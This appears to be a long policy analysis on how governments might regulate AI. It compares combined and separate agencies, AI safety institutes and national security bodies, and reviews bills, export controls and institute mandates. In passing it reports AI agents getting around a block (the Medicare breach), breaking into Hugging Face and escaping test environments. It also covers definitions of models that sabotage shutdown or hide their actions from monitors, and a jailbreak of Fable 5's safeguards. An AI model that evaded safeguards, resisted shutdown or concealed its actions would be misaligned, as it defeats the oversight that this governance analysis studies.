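Biber used the model to predict that agencies would fall short on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with measurable ones, even if no industry had captured them. His main example is the US Forest Service. Congress set it up around 1900 to protect water supplies and produce timber, and laws passed in 1960 and 1976 gave wildlife, recreation and scenery a firm place among its goals. Timber is easy to measure, but rare animals are hard to find and people disagree about what makes a view beautiful. The Service kept increasing timber production in the 1980s. It was slow to collect information about the spotted owl, although biologists had begun to worry in the 1970s about how logging affected the species. In a 1990 survey, the Service's own employees said it concentrated heavily on timber.

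This example fits the prediction, but measurement wasn't the only cause. President Reagan and the congressional committees that controlled the Service's budget wanted more timber, and the Service was partly responding to them. Biber accepts this, but argues that its foresters' training and outlook also kept the Service from learning about its other goals.

Christopher Carrigan tested the idea on a broad set of federal agencies in *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a Harvard dissertation that became a book in 2017. He used the White House budget office's ratings of how well government programmes met their goals, and a survey of federal employees to measure how clearly they understood those goals. Regulators that also had important non-regulatory work, such as collecting revenue, did worse on average at meeting their goals. Their staff were less likely to know how their work fitted the agency's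 aims, but according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's review of the book, Carrigan did not consider this the most important cause. The comparison can't rule out that governments give several functions to agencies whose work is unusually difficult anyway.

Carrigan studied one such agency in detail. The Minerals Management Service, founded in 1982, leased offshore sites to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, and several million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and split it up. A separate revenue office opened that October, and the safety and leasing bureaus split a year later.

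Carrigan found that the conflict between royalties and safety had been exaggerated. The royalty staff already worked independently of the safety regulators, and the main problem was poor coordination, which made the agency worse at collecting revenue. The leasing and safety staff, however, worked closely together. In the agency's last 15 years, politicians and the public wanted more drilling, and this pressure could reach the safety regulators through their links with the leasing staff. Separating leasing from safety weakened those links but couldn't stop politicians from wanting more oil. Carrigan also described a costly cycle in which governments merge agencies to improve coordination, split them to protect a neglected goal, and may later merge them again.

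His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. An agency responsible for both hiring bias and biological weapons would be restraining companies in both roles, so Carrigan's evidence counts against such an agency less than it first appears to. The evidence is more worrying for bodies that both regulate AI developers and promote their industry, as the Commerce Department would under several of the American bills.

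### The case for one agency and the case for two

The best practical reason to give one agency both duties is that they need some of the same people. An engineer who can work out why a hiring model rejects disabled applicants may also be able to check whether a model's safeguards against weapons requests work. Both kinds of harm can also have the same cause, such as a developer testing too little or not monitoring its products after release. A single agency could notice when a company's small failures and its alarming test results had the same cause.

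A combined agency might also be more popular. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public engagement, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. An agency that helps people with such problems would have supporters when legislators looked for budget cuts, though they might defend only the part that helped them. Their preprint is about how to communicate AI risks, so it doesn't show which agencies keep their budgets.

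Finally, combining the duties in one agency avoids a gap between two remits. The Medicare breach did little damage but was a warning about how developers control their agents. An agency for catastrophic risks might have thought it too small to matter, while a consumer agency might have left it to the experts on loss of control.

Supporters of separate agencies can point to how different the work is:

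| | Present-day harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Records of many real decisions | Tests, exercises and intelligence about events that may never have happened |
| Secrecy | Publishing findings helps victims and warns other companies | Publishing some findings could help an attacker |
| Time horizon | Weeks or months for each case | Years of preparation, then perhaps a few hours to act |
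| Constituencies | Workers, consumers and civil rights groups | Security services, health officials and AI researchers |

Secrecy is probably the hardest of these to manage in one agency. Staff who handle biological test results need security clearances and locked rooms, while staff who handle complaints need to talk to the public. The agency might classify too little, or so much that applicants would find it harder to prove discrimination. Having two missions also makes recruitment harder. Biber explains that public agencies often pay less than private employers and attract good people by offering a clear mission. A discrimination lawyer and a biosecurity specialist may want to work for quite different organisations.

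### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Some critics say that attention to existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in online survey experiments. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then rated how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes as saying that the study had 10,800 participants, who consistently prioritized current threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

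This is good evidence against the claim that reading about one danger makes people forget the other. It is much weaker evidence about agencies, because survey participants can worry more about one danger without worrying less about the other, while a director with 100 staff has to divide them between the two. The experiments also measured responses to headlines rather than budget decisions made over years.

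The experiments mainly tested whether concern about catastrophic risks draws attention away from present harms, whereas the agency in the example has the opposite problem. If the public cares more about present harms, legislators will probably ask a combined agency about those first. The findings are therefore reassuring about public debate, but they give some support to the fear that a combined agency would neglect catastrophic risks. Gilardi sensibly says that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'", as the University of Zurich reports, but that doesn't settle how to organise a government.

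### Senator Cantwell's framework

On 7 October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that covers both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. According to MeriTalk, NIST would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through cyber attacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of control, and agents that escape secure testing environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously. Before a model's release, auditors would check that its developer met the standards. Developers would also have to report serious incidents.

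The same framework calls for protections for children and workers. It would require human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and give people a way to challenge decisions that AI influenced. It also proposes a secure channel to China for urgent warnings about AI incidents.

A single law can divide responsibility among several agencies. According to MeriTalk's summary, NIST would be responsible for the catastrophic-risk standards, but the summary names no body to hear challenges from rejected job applicants. Congress could leave those challenges to the existing enforcers and still pass everything together. The sponsors would keep the political benefit of a broad package, since a senator who cares mainly about children's safety might vote for model testing as part of the deal. No director would have to choose between present-day harms and catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy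 on the AI Exponential* (2026) divides the subject earlier, with one framework for dangerous models and another for workers and the economy.

The risk of dilution would return if Congress gave the whole framework to one new regulator. The regulator could receive challenges to decisions about jobs, medical care and loans every day, each with a named person waiting for an answer, but might go months without a report of a lost agent. Krishnan (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*, reports that Cantwell wants the federal standards to be enforceable, so somebody will need the power to enforce them. NIST would be an odd choice because it is mainly a scientific body.

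The framework handles case A better than several bills before Congress. It specifically mentions agents that escape a test, and it would make developers report a loss of control over autonomous agents.

### Protecting the neglected duty

A legislature that wants one agency can give each duty its own budget. In the example, a rule that 50 salaries are only for disaster preparation would stop the director from moving those people to complaints, but it wouldn't ensure that they prepared well. They might still come to focus on whatever was easiest to count, such as the number of workshops they held.

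Separate divisions protect a duty more firmly, especially if each has its own head. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress formally placed the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inside the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. But the president appoints the bureau's director, and according to Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?*, the Federal Reserve's board doesn't review the bureau's rules, enforcement actions or budget, so the arrangement is close to having two agencies. Congress made a smaller change to bank supervision, which stayed with the Federal Reserve but gained its own vice chair on the board.

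*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) warns practitioners that dividing missions inside an agency can cause coordination failures, while ranking them can lead staff to neglect the lower-ranked goals. The royalty collectors at the Minerals Management Service suffered from their independence within the agency. If an AI agency's two divisions stopped sharing engineers and information, there would be little reason to keep them together.

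A cheaper option is to make the agency report to the legislature separately on each duty, stating each year how many people worked on it and what they achieved. Legislators could then see if staff were moving away from preparation. Such reports can become a formality, however. American agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects since 1970, and Biber notes that by 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year.

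Making preparation measurable would help more. Surprise exercises like Bunn's mock attacks, with a dangerous capability hidden in a model, could show whether staff found it and how many hours they took to reach someone who could stop the release. This would weaken the second assumption of the multitask model, so the director would have less to gain by moving people to complaints. The exercises would have to vary, or staff would learn to pass them without becoming better prepared.

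### Cases B and C in the same month

Suppose a combined agency has 12 engineers who can examine AI models. A developer reports that its new model, due for release in three weeks, may give novices real help with a biological weapon (case B). Checking the result and the safeguards will take eight engineers the full three weeks. In the same week, 300 rejected applicants complain about a hiring system (case C). A proper investigation needs six engineers for three weeks, so the agency is two engineers short.

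Without protection for case B, the director will be under pressure to favour the applicants. They have lawyers and elected representatives, and some are talking to reporters. The developer's report is secret, so nobody outside can ask why the review is going slowly. A director who understands the danger may still put the model first, but the arrangement depends on her judgement and her willingness to accept criticism she can't fully answer.

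If the legislature has reserved eight engineers for catastrophic risks, they finish the review before the planned release. The other four engineers need four and a half weeks for the hiring investigation instead of three. That delay is unfair to applicants who need work, but a tribunal can compensate them later, whereas a dangerous model may be impossible to recall.

Combining the duties could also have benefits. If the hiring system runs on the same developer's model, the agency may already have technical documents that an employment regulator would spend months trying to get. The agency would need rules on which documents the applicants' lawyers could see, since the same documents might describe the model's knowledge of pathogens. The eight reserved engineers could help with hiring cases in quieter months, provided their division head could recall them the same day.

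If the government instead left the hiring investigation with the existing enforcers and had the AI agency lend them engineers, the applicants might still wait longer for technical help whenever the agency needed those engineers to work on a dangerous model.

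## Giving AI safety institutes a wider mandate

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. They already have contacts with developers and employ some of the government engineers best able to examine a dangerous model, so widening an existing institute's mandate looks quicker than building a regulator.

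### What the British and American institutes have

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could test for national security dangers, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

The American equivalent is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It began as an AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

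| Part of ownership | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Serious AI risks with security implications | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Right to information | None; relies on voluntary agreements | None; relies on voluntary agreements |
| Authority to act | None over developers | None over developers |
| Money and staff | Roughly $80–90 million a year | $10–15 million a year, and less than a third of the UK's staff |
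| Who answers for failure | Ministers, to Parliament | The Commerce Secretary, to the president and Congress |

The budget figures are approximate because the sources count differently. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds $5 million, half of a two-year, $10 million loan, and puts British funding at almost six times the total.

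Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre needed more money to recruit experts who could easily earn more in industry. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year. His bill to write it into law would provide $20 million.

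Both institutes get models through voluntary agreements. On 5 May 2026 the US centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none, which is useful because safeguards can hide what a model is capable of. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* explains that the centre later renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

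Voluntary testing has produced useful results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that the American centre found.

Accountability is weaker than the table suggests. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the British institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond and then offered a date when members would be away. The American centre has had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

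### How the mandates changed

The British institute launched with the aim of exploring all AI risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI (quoted by Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*). Its scope narrowed when it was renamed in February 2025. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from the science and technology department (DSIT). It also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and a partnership with the defence ministry's scientists.

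Bias in hiring software (case C) therefore lies outside the institute's focus. The focus does include loss of control, although the press release concentrated on criminals and other hostile users. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might also come "from the models themselves".

The American renaming in 2025 had a different purpose. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reports that the department said earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre became responsible for assessing foreign AI systems and representing the United States in international discussions. Its current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against "burdensome and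 unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The same small staff must therefore look for dangers in American models and defend their developers against foreign rules, which could dilute the centre's mandate.

The American centre's remit doesn't mention loss of control, but the centre has worked on it by helping to produce the October practices for developers whose agents exceed their limits.

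In 2026 both institutes moved closer to the centre of government. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported in November that officials had asked the American centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the centre's findings, while others hoped it would gain more money and influence. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, ministers were still working out many of the details.

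### The promised British law

The British institute still has no statutory footing. After the 2024 election, Kyle told technology companies that a forthcoming AI bill would make it an arm's-length body, which ministers don't run from day to day. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, the minister's written answer promised no such powers and said that expert regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The bill had still not appeared in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

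Another MP asked Narayan in May 2026 whether voluntary commitments were enough. He pointed to existing rules on the use of AI and new powers over illegal content from chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). Neither would give the institute a right to test an unreleased model.

### From a test result to a decision

The British institute's work on Anthropic's Mythos model shows how evidence reaches ministers. Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute found it substantially better at cyber attacks than any it had assessed before. The institute also estimated that frontier models' cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the government cited both findings in its *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. The government acted quickly, but its letter went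 to businesses that might be attacked, and no minister had the power to make Anthropic change the model because of the test.

On 12 June 2026 the American government used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but its testers had little influence on the decision. The centre had apparently tested the technology a few days earlier, and officials briefed Fall on what it could do. Transformer reports that the outcome depended much more on a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

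The British institute has also published research on what it calls cheating, where a model pursues something outside its task or breaks the rules it was given. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports the institute's concern that more capable models might cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage. The Medicare agent did something similar when it got around a block to finish its research. A developer could respond by changing its training or sealing off its tests. The National Cyber Security Centre could warn organisations to protect their systems, and ministers could propose a law. But neither the institute nor the cyber security centre can order a developer to change its tests.

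### Three possible powers

The smallest change would be to give the institutes a legal right of access to models and to records of how they behave. This would let testing continue when a developer lost interest, but a British right might not cover models that aren't sold in Britain. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute and said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that condition wouldn't have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't selling it there. An American right would cover more developers, because most of the leading ones are based in the United States.

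With the power to set standards, the institute could specify how developers test their models and contain their agents. The main difficulty is that the science is immature. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there was no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on a task like booking a flight. Earlier tests checked whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. A dangerous agent might therefore meet a legal standard based on such a test. The institute could reduce this problem by first setting rules for logs and containment, which don't require a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is.

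The strongest power would be to block a model's release, which several American bills would give to the Commerce Department. Scientists can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but someone also has to weigh that danger against the model's benefits. A block can also affect trade. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off American ones. Published criteria would help, since much of this objection is about secrecy, but in case B, the biological weapon, some of the reasons for a block would have to stay secret.

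### Would enforcement spoil the testing?

The main objection to all of this is that a tester with the power to punish will learn less. The argument has four premises:

1. Testers depend on help that developers choose to give, such as early models and frank explanations from engineers.
2. Developers give this help partly because an alarming result costs them little.
3. They will give less of it if the tester can fine them or block a release.
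4. Legal powers can't make up for what the tester loses.

Aviation offers some support for the first three. In 1975 the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a programme for pilots and others to report safety problems. Many were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly.

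The fourth premise depends on how easily the government can discover what a company is hiding. Suppose a developer finds a worrying result, and the institute's help in fixing it is worth $10 million. If sharing the result brings a 30% chance of a block that costs $50 million, the expected cost is $15 million, so the developer loses $5 million on average by sharing. If the government has a 10% chance of discovering a hidden result, the fine for hiding it must exceed $50 million to make sharing the better choice. If inspectors can search the developer's records and would find the result half the time, a fine of just over $10 million is enough. These figures are invented, but they show why a power to punish works badly without a right to information.

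A government can also separate the right to information from the power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can compel witnesses and documents but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the transport secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department. An AI institute could similarly have a right of access, with penalties for refusing it, while another body decided what to do about its findings. Australia plans a similar division of work between its new regulator and its AI Safety Institute.

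The comparison with air crashes has limits. A crash is hard to hide, whereas an AI incident may leave traces only in a company's logs. A 90-day response would also be too slow for a model due for release in three weeks.

Supporters of legal powers reply that voluntary cooperation can end at any time. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the British institute had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the National Cyber Director's office. The institute still had some access, having tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 12 October Narayan said it was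 testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he said a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

The episode is strong evidence that voluntary access is fragile, but weaker evidence that a British law would make it more reliable. If a British legal duty conflicted with a White House request, a developer might delay its British launch.

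Another part of the objection is that government scientists may become less candid if each report could end up in court, and may hold back provisional findings that other researchers could use. However, keeping testing apart from enforcement does not guarantee candour. The American centre had no power to punish anyone, yet in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. A legal right to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details, would probably do more for candour than denying the institute enforcement powers.

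### Case A with each power

If Australia's AI Safety Institute had held a right of access in June 2026, its usefulness would have depended on what it covered. Access to models shortly before release would have come too late. Access to the logs of OpenAI's internal evaluation might have revealed the Medicare breach during the 54 days before the company documented it. But inspectors who read 100 of 10,000 runs at random would have had only a 1% chance of picking the relevant one. They would have done better to search every log automatically for connections to government websites.

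With the power to set standards, the institute could have prevented the breach, for instance by requiring developers to keep agents off the open internet during tests unless a person approved the connection. It could also have required prompt notice, as the FRONTIER Act's reporting rule would. The institute would still have needed someone to enforce these standards against an American company.

It matters who has the duty to report. Britain is considering incident reporting through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, warned that the duty might fall only on operators of essential services and not on AI companies (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). In case A the operator, Services Australia, hadn't noticed the breach, so it couldn't have reported it.

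The power to block a release would have done little in June, because OpenAI wasn't asking to release the agent. From August the institute could have refused to clear OpenAI's next model until the company had checked its old logs and told the victims. But if OpenAI had expected this, it would have had a reason not to look through those logs in the first place.

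## National security agencies and loss of control

None of these powers would let a safety institute deal with an AI agent that was still loose at three in the morning. Security agencies run operations centres around the clock, handle secrets every day and have practice in emergencies, so they are an obvious alternative owner for loss of control. The argument for choosing them goes like this:

1. Loss of control could be sudden and severe.
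2. Detecting it and responding to it would take classified knowledge, round-the-clock operations and emergency powers.
3. Security agencies have all of these.
4. They should therefore own the risk.

### What security agencies are built for

Some incidents unfold quickly, and an emergency team might have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the Medicare breach sat in OpenAI's records for weeks before anyone noticed it, and an emergency team could not have responded until then. If control is lost passively, as people gradually stop supervising a system, regular inspections would probably help more than a crisis centre. Neither incident was a catastrophe, so the claim about severity is a forecast about more capable models, though it is still a good reason to prepare.

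Classified knowledge helps with some of the work. An intelligence agency that knows which software flaws foreign spies exploit can judge the danger posed by a model that can find such flaws. However, the evidence that an AI agent has escaped will mostly be in the developer's logs. Those are commercial secrets, and even an official with the highest security clearance needs a legal right to read them.

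A civilian regulator could afford to operate round the clock, as national security agencies do. Keeping two people on duty at all times takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten people working 35 hours each, plus a few more to cover holidays and sickness. Emergency powers come from legislation, so a legislature can give them to any body it chooses.

The largest problem is that security agencies exist mainly to watch adversaries. The NSA gathers intelligence abroad, and American law restricts its spying on Americans. But a loss of control may start with a system in an American company's data centre. The company presumably wants its system back under control, and its engineers know the most about how to do that. Dealing with such a company is closer to an aviation inspector's work than a spy's. If a foreign state steals a model or tampers with it, however, a security agency would be the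 natural lead.

### Four candidates

The United States has at least four candidates, although CISA is itself part of Homeland Security.

| Candidate | What it could do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| NSA (intelligence) | Judge a model's hacking ability; look for an escaped agent on foreign networks | General authority over American companies |
| CISA (cyber defence) | Order civilian federal agencies to protect their systems; warn everyone else | Authority to make a developer stop a model |
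| Energy Department | Run secret tests at its nuclear weapons laboratories, which have cleared scientists and very powerful computers | A legal role in overseeing AI developers |
| Department of Homeland Security | Coordinate the response when an incident affects hospitals, power and transport together | A large staff of frontier-model specialists |

The NSA has received the biggest formal role so far. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order under which the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of how well a model can hack. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Axios' *AI+ Government* points out that the order gave no role to the Commerce Department's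 AI testing centre, although the order told the agencies to consult the head of NIST, the centre's parent body.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't make the NSA responsible for loss of control. The NSA could discover that a model was outstanding at hacking without having any duty to check whether the model stayed within its instructions. The order also expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

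### Testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress on 29 September 2025. The bill would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. The department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

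The ban is weaker than it sounds because a developer has to take part in the programme but doesn't have to pass any test. If the department's scientists found that a model tried to escape its controls, they would give the developer a report and recommend ways to contain the model, but the developer could still release it. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill also calls for options, including nationalisation, to prevent or manage superintelligence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

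The bill also mixes very different subjects. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control, adversaries' use of AI as a weapon, and threats to critical infrastructure, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A weapons laboratory is better suited to testing whether a model helps with a nuclear device than to studying wages. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding, so the department would have to use staff who already have other duties, which is usually how mandate dilution starts.

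The definition of loss of control is very wide, covering any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The Medicare agent would qualify, but so might a chatbot that wrote 300 words when asked for 200. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

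### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July, covers what happens after something goes wrong. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely.

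An order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.
2. The Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Examples are a model that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage.
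3. The Secretary orders a proportionate response, from suspending one account to shutting down the model.
4. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, and warns users where it can.
5. CISA verifies that the company has complied, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is nearly 15 days' AI revenue for the smallest company the bill covers.

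This addresses loss of control much more directly than the Energy Department's tests, and the right to appeal without delaying the order suits emergencies. But the Secretary has to determine that an incident has already happened, so an alarming test result would not be enough. A shutdown order also affects only the copies a company controls. If a model had copied its own weights to somebody else's server, that copy would keep running even if the company fully obeyed the order.

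In August, Ted Lieu's office (2026) said he wanted Congress to pass the bill that year, but it was still in committee at the start of December.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

While Congress debated, the Commerce Department used a law written for other purposes. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was intended for general use. Amazon researchers bypassed those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

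At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

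The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown called this use of the powers novel because the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter went beyond the law.

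The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

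Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later reported that every other model it had tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence that would let anyone check. Thomas and colleagues add that critics found the choice of "trusted" organisations unfair and opaque.

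Members of Congress objected to the procedure. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments have a say in ordinary licence applications. So the government used a national security law without the formal agreement of the departments whose expertise is the main argument for treating AI as a security matter. Kessler said his department's AI testing centre was responsible for assessing the risk. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

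The episode does show that a government can act fast, since the letter came three days after the release. But the department learned of the problem from a report by another company's researchers, and it had to describe the danger as one of foreign access. That description would fit poorly if a model escaped inside an American company with no foreign user involved. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control with technical thresholds, so that all developers know what would worry the government. Such a control would address much of the unfairness, but it would still be an export rule.

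### Secrecy, self-interest and the race with China

Secrecy makes it hard to correct a security agency's mistakes. Under the June order, both the NSA's test and the threshold for a covered model are secret. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, wrote that developers could decline the voluntary programme but "can't decline the label" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026)). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that secrecy could let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

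Keeping a hacking test secret is defensible, since developers could train a model to do well or badly on a published one. But the White House also had no plans to publish the framework for the voluntary reviews, which it finished in August, Fortune (2026) reported. The order did not classify the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

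Public oversight of national security agencies is also weaker. Kessler had to answer awkward questions about the Anthropic letter in an open hearing, whereas an intelligence chief could have asked to answer them in a closed one. Legislators who hear secret evidence can't easily tell voters what is wrong with it.

Security agencies also want to use AI. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is valuable to it. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed it to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and that in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.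 When the export controls followed in June, some observers saw them as another punishment. Others thought Anthropic had prompted the controls by advertising how dangerous its model was.

There is no proof that the dispute caused the letter. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who now leads the Super Intelligence Force's work on incident reporting, had publicly attacked the company. A developer that has just lost control of a system might hesitate to report it to an official who is also a dissatisfied customer. However, armed forces have a strong interest in AI that obeys orders, and they may be less tolerant of an unreliable system than a company with a launch date to meet.

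The last objection is that security officials tend to see AI as a race. Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who leads the Force, said that "the risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)). He argued that being first would better position the United States to deal with the other risks. This is plausible for dangers from a rival's AI but much less so for loss of control, because the remedy may be to stop a leading model for weeks, and someone who mainly fears falling behind will see each week as a loss.

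The fear of falling behind has already affected policy. Trump rejected an earlier version of the June order, which had a 90-day review period, saying he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. The final order shortened the period to 30 days. But staying ahead does not always take priority, since the same government shut off two of the country's most advanced models ten days later.

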